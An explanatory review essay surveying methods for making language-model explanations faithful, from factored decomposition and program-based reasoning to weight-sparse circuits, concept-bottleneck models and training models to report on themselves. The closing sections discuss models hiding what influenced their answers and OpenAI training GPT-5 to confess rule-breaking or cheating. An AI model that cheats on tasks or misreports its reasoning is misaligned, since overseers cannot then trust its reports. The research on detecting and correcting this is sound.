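DeepSeek's language reward and OpenAI's prover-verifier game made models' writing easier to read or check, but neither required the model to report how it had reached its answer. Some researchers try to make explanations faithful by building them into the computation, as MYCIN's rule trace was. Others keep the model's design and train it to report accurately on itself. Building the explanation in can guarantee that it is faithful for part of the path from question to answer, with drawbacks that range from losing a few points of accuracy to needing a thousand times the computing. Training has so far improved models' reports without guaranteeing that they are accurate.

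### Answering the parts of a question separately

A model writing a chain of thought can see the whole prompt, so parts of the prompt can influence it without being mentioned. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, addressed this with factored decomposition, which hides most of the prompt from the model. The model splits a question into simpler ones and answers each in a fresh context containing only that subquestion. It can use the answers to revise the remaining subquestions. It then reads all the subquestions and answers before answering the original question.

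Suppose a bank asks a model whether to lend to an applicant, and the prompt includes the applicant's postcode. One subquestion is whether someone with a certain income can afford certain repayments. The postcode can't influence that answer because it isn't in the model's input for the subquestion. But it is in the input when the model chooses the subquestions, and again at the final step, where the model can ignore any of the answers. The method also doesn't reveal how the model answers each subquestion.

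The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions to test a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. They also tried an intermediate method, in which the model writes and answers its subquestions in a single context.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
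| Accuracy lost when the prompt is biased | 11.3 points | 16.0 points | 3.6 points |

Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, increasing errors by 30%. The same model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples and answered without reasoning, so factored decomposition kept only a third of the accuracy gained from reasoning. Factored decomposition also needs several model runs per question, so the loss could be larger with equal computing.

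Writing subquestions in one context barely lowered accuracy and made the answer depend much more on the text. But it also made the model easier to sway with a biased prompt, such as one where the user suggests a wrong answer. Only separating the contexts reduced this effect. Subtracting the losses in the last row from the accuracies in the first suggests that, with biased prompts, factored decomposition would score about 78% and ordinary chain of thought about 75%. The capability tax may therefore be negative when a prompt is likely to mislead the model.

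### Running the reasoning as a program

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a model write its reasoning as a program and used the program's output as the answer. In one example, Rob takes 2 hours to shingle a house, and Royce takes twice as long plus 40 minutes. Using an ordinary chain of thought, the model mixed up hours and minutes and answered 120. With the new method, it wrote one line setting Rob's time to 2 × 60 and another setting Royce's to twice that plus 40. A Python interpreter ran these lines and returned the correct answer, 280.

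Running the program produced the answer, so the program is a faithful account of how the answer followed from its own statements. Lyu and colleagues say that the earlier step, in which the model turns the question into a program, remains opaque. If the model had seen a hint that the answer was 280, it could have written a program to reach 280, and the program would not mention the hint.

The facts in the program can also be wrong. When asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model correctly answered yes, but its reasoning included the statement that Pakistan comprises Pakistan, Afghanistan and India. The guarantee also doesn't cover the plain-English comments, which a reader who can't program would rely on, because the interpreter skips them. MYCIN's English was generated from the code it ran, whereas here the model writes both the English and the code, and nothing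 ensures that they agree.

The accuracy results for OpenAI's Codex model varied widely by task. In the last two columns, the model made 40 attempts and gave its most common answer.

| Task | Chain of thought | Program | Chain of thought, 40 attempts | Program, 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 63.3% | 72.3% | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| Working out dates | 59.9% | 81.6% | 63.8% | 85.5% |
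| Family relationships | 48.5% | 58.9% | 45.7% | 71.9% |
| General knowledge in several steps | 72.5% | 63.0% | 79.8% | 65.2% |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that faithfulness and accuracy reinforce each other. A simpler explanation for much of the accuracy gain is that the interpreter doesn't make the model's arithmetic mistakes. When the researchers had the model, instead of the interpreter, work out the result of its program, its maths score fell by 50.8 points. Isolating the effect of faithfulness would require comparing the method with a model that is free to run programs or not, and to use or ignore their results. The gain might well disappear in that comparison.

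On general knowledge questions, the model did worse with the program. Codex had probably seen little of the logic language Datalog in training, and 29% of the errors the researchers examined involved Datalog syntax. Better models make fewer such mistakes, but some questions can't be translated into a program at all. *FLARE* (2024) gives the example "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?", which has no strict definition that a program could use.

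Translation was still a weakness in later work. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) found that an ordinary chain of thought was more accurate than solver-based methods even on formal logic, which ought to suit a solver. Two common errors were giving a logical relation the wrong number of items and writing symbols the solver couldn't read. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that translation can lose information the problem needs, and that the solver's search can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

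The 2026 successors mostly relax the requirement. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) loosens the logic when the translation contains errors or the statements don't determine a single answer. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) has a language model add missing common-sense facts for the solver, and sometimes takes the answer from ordinary chains of thought instead. Its reasoning was "faithful" in 85% of the cases it answered correctly, compared with 72% for a plain chain of thought from the same 8-billion-parameter model. But the researchers were checking by hand whether the reasoning was sound, not whether it produced the answer. The solver's guarantee doesn't apply to the answers that came from chains of thought.

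### Networks with very few connections

These methods treat the model as a closed box. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the inside readable. A transformer's weights are the numbers that determine how strongly one part affects another, and in an ordinary, "dense" model nearly all of them are nonzero. After each training step, the OpenAI researchers set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero, so each part was connected to few others.

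They trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. One was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The researchers removed every part the model didn't need for the task and were left with a circuit of 12 parts and 9 connections, which works as follows:

1. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. The first is positive for any opening quotation mark. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
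2. A later layer uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where its sign determines which mark the model writes.

Across the tasks, circuits in sparse models were about a sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Deleting only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task, so the model depended on the circuit.

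Another circuit allowed a more demanding test. The model has to close nested lists with two brackets and flat ones with one. The circuit showed that the model judged depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text, instead of counting them. If so, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as flat. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This explanation predicted an error that nobody had been looking for, whereas Claude's account of carrying the 1 would have led an observer to expect the wrong errors.

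The guarantee here is that the model computes with the connections in the circuit. The names people give the parts may still be wrong. The circuit may also be incomplete, because the researchers tested it by freezing everything else at its average value, which they acknowledge is an imperfect check. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and 32 of those connections do something other than this task.

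Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable capability. They see room for improvement but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the capability of leading models. People also have to interpret the circuits. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they seemed simple.

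*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach from circuits to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can each be explained, far more than in dense models. This makes the sparse models easier to interpret but does not reduce the computing they require.

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that convert the internal numbers of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. Bridges could help people study ordinary models with fewer resources, but the sparse model is then a description of the dense model and has to be tested like any other description.

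### Models built around named concepts

A less drastic design makes only the last step readable. In a strict "concept bottleneck", the model scores a list of named concepts, then bases its answer on those scores alone. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this restriction often lowers accuracy because the list leaves out information the task needs. Newer designs therefore add a channel for information the list doesn't cover.

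Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs built the largest example, Steerling-8B, which they describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They labelled over a trillion tokens of training text using a library of about 33,000 concepts. Near the end of its computation, the model represents its internal state as the sum of named concepts, concepts it learnt without names, and a remainder. The score for each possible next word is then exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. For example, "goal" might get 4 points from named concepts such as football, 1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder, for a total of 6.

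The arithmetic is guaranteed, much as it would have been if INTERNIST-1 had printed its points. The explanation does not cover how the model decided that football was relevant, because that happens in the ordinary transformer layers below. A concept's name can also be incomplete, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. When a language model rated how well each concept's favoured words matched its label, the average score was 3.77 out of 5.

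By the researchers' measure, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the finished model's predictions. In the invented example, the same measure would give 92%, although named concepts supply only two thirds of the score. Removing the remainder would have raised the figure to 100%, but the researchers kept it because removing it in a small trial reduced capability too much.

Madsen and colleagues set out to challenge the assumption that readable models must be less capable, as Rudin had done for tables of data. They trained small models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computing. Each tenfold increase reduced the prediction error of the ordinary models by about 13% and that of the concept models by about 15%. The concept models improved faster because the smallest ones start at a disadvantage, not because concepts make models learn faster.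 The library is a fixed size, so it takes up 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of one with 8 billion. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) shows the same burden at a tiny scale, where an ordinary model has 4.21 million parameters and the concept-based versions have between 4.92 and 9.78 million. The trend is good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow with size, but it doesn't show how many points a finished model loses.

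The researchers compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven tests, while the others ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of about 58%. It beat only LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, and it would trail both by one or two points without the grade-school maths test. They scored 13.1% and 17.4% on that test, while Steerling scored 44.4% after a late stage of training that included extra maths. The models also differ in their training data, and Steerling fills in masked words within a block of text instead of always writing the next one. An ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data would be a better comparison, but the researchers don't report one.

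### Training a model to report on itself

Retraining a model to describe itself takes far fewer resources than redesigning it, but it is hard to know what a correct description would be. Researchers address this by changing something, observing how the answer changes, and rewarding descriptions that match the effect.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) added text to questions and rewarded a model for mentioning the addition in its explanation if it changed the model's answer, and for leaving it out if it didn't. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether the motive was to be helpful or to take credit. The researchers inserted the word "secretly" into this question. In others, they added a remark, such as a teacher's opinion of the answer.

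They measured success as a correlation between the two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. On a test with equal numbers of influential and harmless additions, and errors split evenly between them, a correlation of 0.6 means the model gets 80 of 100 cases right, compared with 50 for guessing. The two 8-billion-parameter models started near zero. After training, they reached 0.536 and 0.404 on inserted words, and 0.664 and 0.607 on biased remarks. The paper reports the same last two figures for another training method, so one pair may be a mistake.

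The skill carried over to new sets of questions but barely to new kinds of influence. One model trained on inserted words scored only 0.178 on biased remarks, which is about 59 cases in 100, and the other combinations did no better. A model trained to disclose the influence of a teacher's opinion may therefore fail to disclose the influence of a postcode. Explanations also became shorter, which reduces false mentions but gives the reader less information.

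Cheah and colleagues didn't measure whether the models became worse at answering the questions. They also determined before training which additions influenced the models' decisions, so some of the improvement may have come from those decisions changing to fit the rewarded explanations.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used a simpler method, training models on one-word explanations built to match the models' own predictions. This raised the faithfulness scores of 13-billion-parameter models by 0.115, 0.094 and 0.292 for three styles of explanation. Training the models on correct answers alone raised the scores by less than 0.01 in many cases and sometimes lowered them.

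Another approach avoids the risk to performance by leaving the original model untouched and training a copy to describe it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In one task, the copy had to predict whether removing a hint would change the original's answer, and if so, to what. In another, as the original completed "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replaced part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a sentence about Rome, and the copy had to predict the result. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right when the original was Qwen3-8B.

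| Model making the prediction | Removing a hint | Changing the internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

The comparison with Llama is more informative, because Llama had the same training and presumably learnt what such answers look like, but it described Qwen less well than Qwen's own copy did. This suggests that a model can use information about its own workings that other models lack. The copy still gives a reconstructive explanation, as the translator models did with a solver's working, and it was wrong about one hint in six. Li and colleagues advise checking such descriptions against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

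OpenAI has applied a related idea to misconduct by training a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession" after finishing a task, stating whether it had broken the rules it was supposed to follow. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that a quarter of the training included this step. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI compare it to an "anonymous tip line" whose callers keep whatever they gained. The confession is rewarded only for honesty and does not change the reward for the task, so the model loses no reward by admitting to cheating. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* explains that separating the two rewards should leave performance unaffected, though this is an expectation rather than a measurement. Confessions also cover only breaches the model can recognise, and most influences on an answer break no rule.

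### The costs side by side

| Method | What is guaranteed | What is not | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subquestions in separate contexts | Each subquestion's answer depends on nothing outside that subquestion | The choice of subquestions and the final step | 4.2 points of accuracy, plus extra runs |
| Program and solver | The answer comes from running the program | Why the model wrote that program | From 9.5 points lost to 21.7 gained, with one attempt |
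| Weight-sparse network | The model computes with the connections shown | The names of the parts and the completeness of the circuit | 100 to 1,000 times the computing |
| Concept-based model | Contributions add up exactly to each word's score | How the model arrived at the concepts, and what the unnamed ones mean | About 6 points below the average of similar-sized models, which had 2 to 16 times the training computing |
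| Rewarding accurate disclosure | Nothing | The whole report | Task performance not measured |
| Trained copy as explainer | Nothing | The whole report | None to the original model, plus training and running the copy |
| Confessions | Nothing | The whole report | Designed to leave task performance unchanged |

The penalty for faithfulness seems to grow with how much of the model the design's guarantee covers. A solver or a concept module makes only the last stage readable and leaves the earlier computation unconstrained. Weight-sparse networks expose the computation itself and carry by far the largest penalty. But four designs tested on different models and tasks can't establish a rule, and factors other than faithfulness clearly affected two of the scores, namely the interpreter's perfect arithmetic and Steerling's smaller training budget.

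A developer who relies on models trained to report what influenced their answers also has to test those reports in every new model, with new experiments for each kind of influence that matters.
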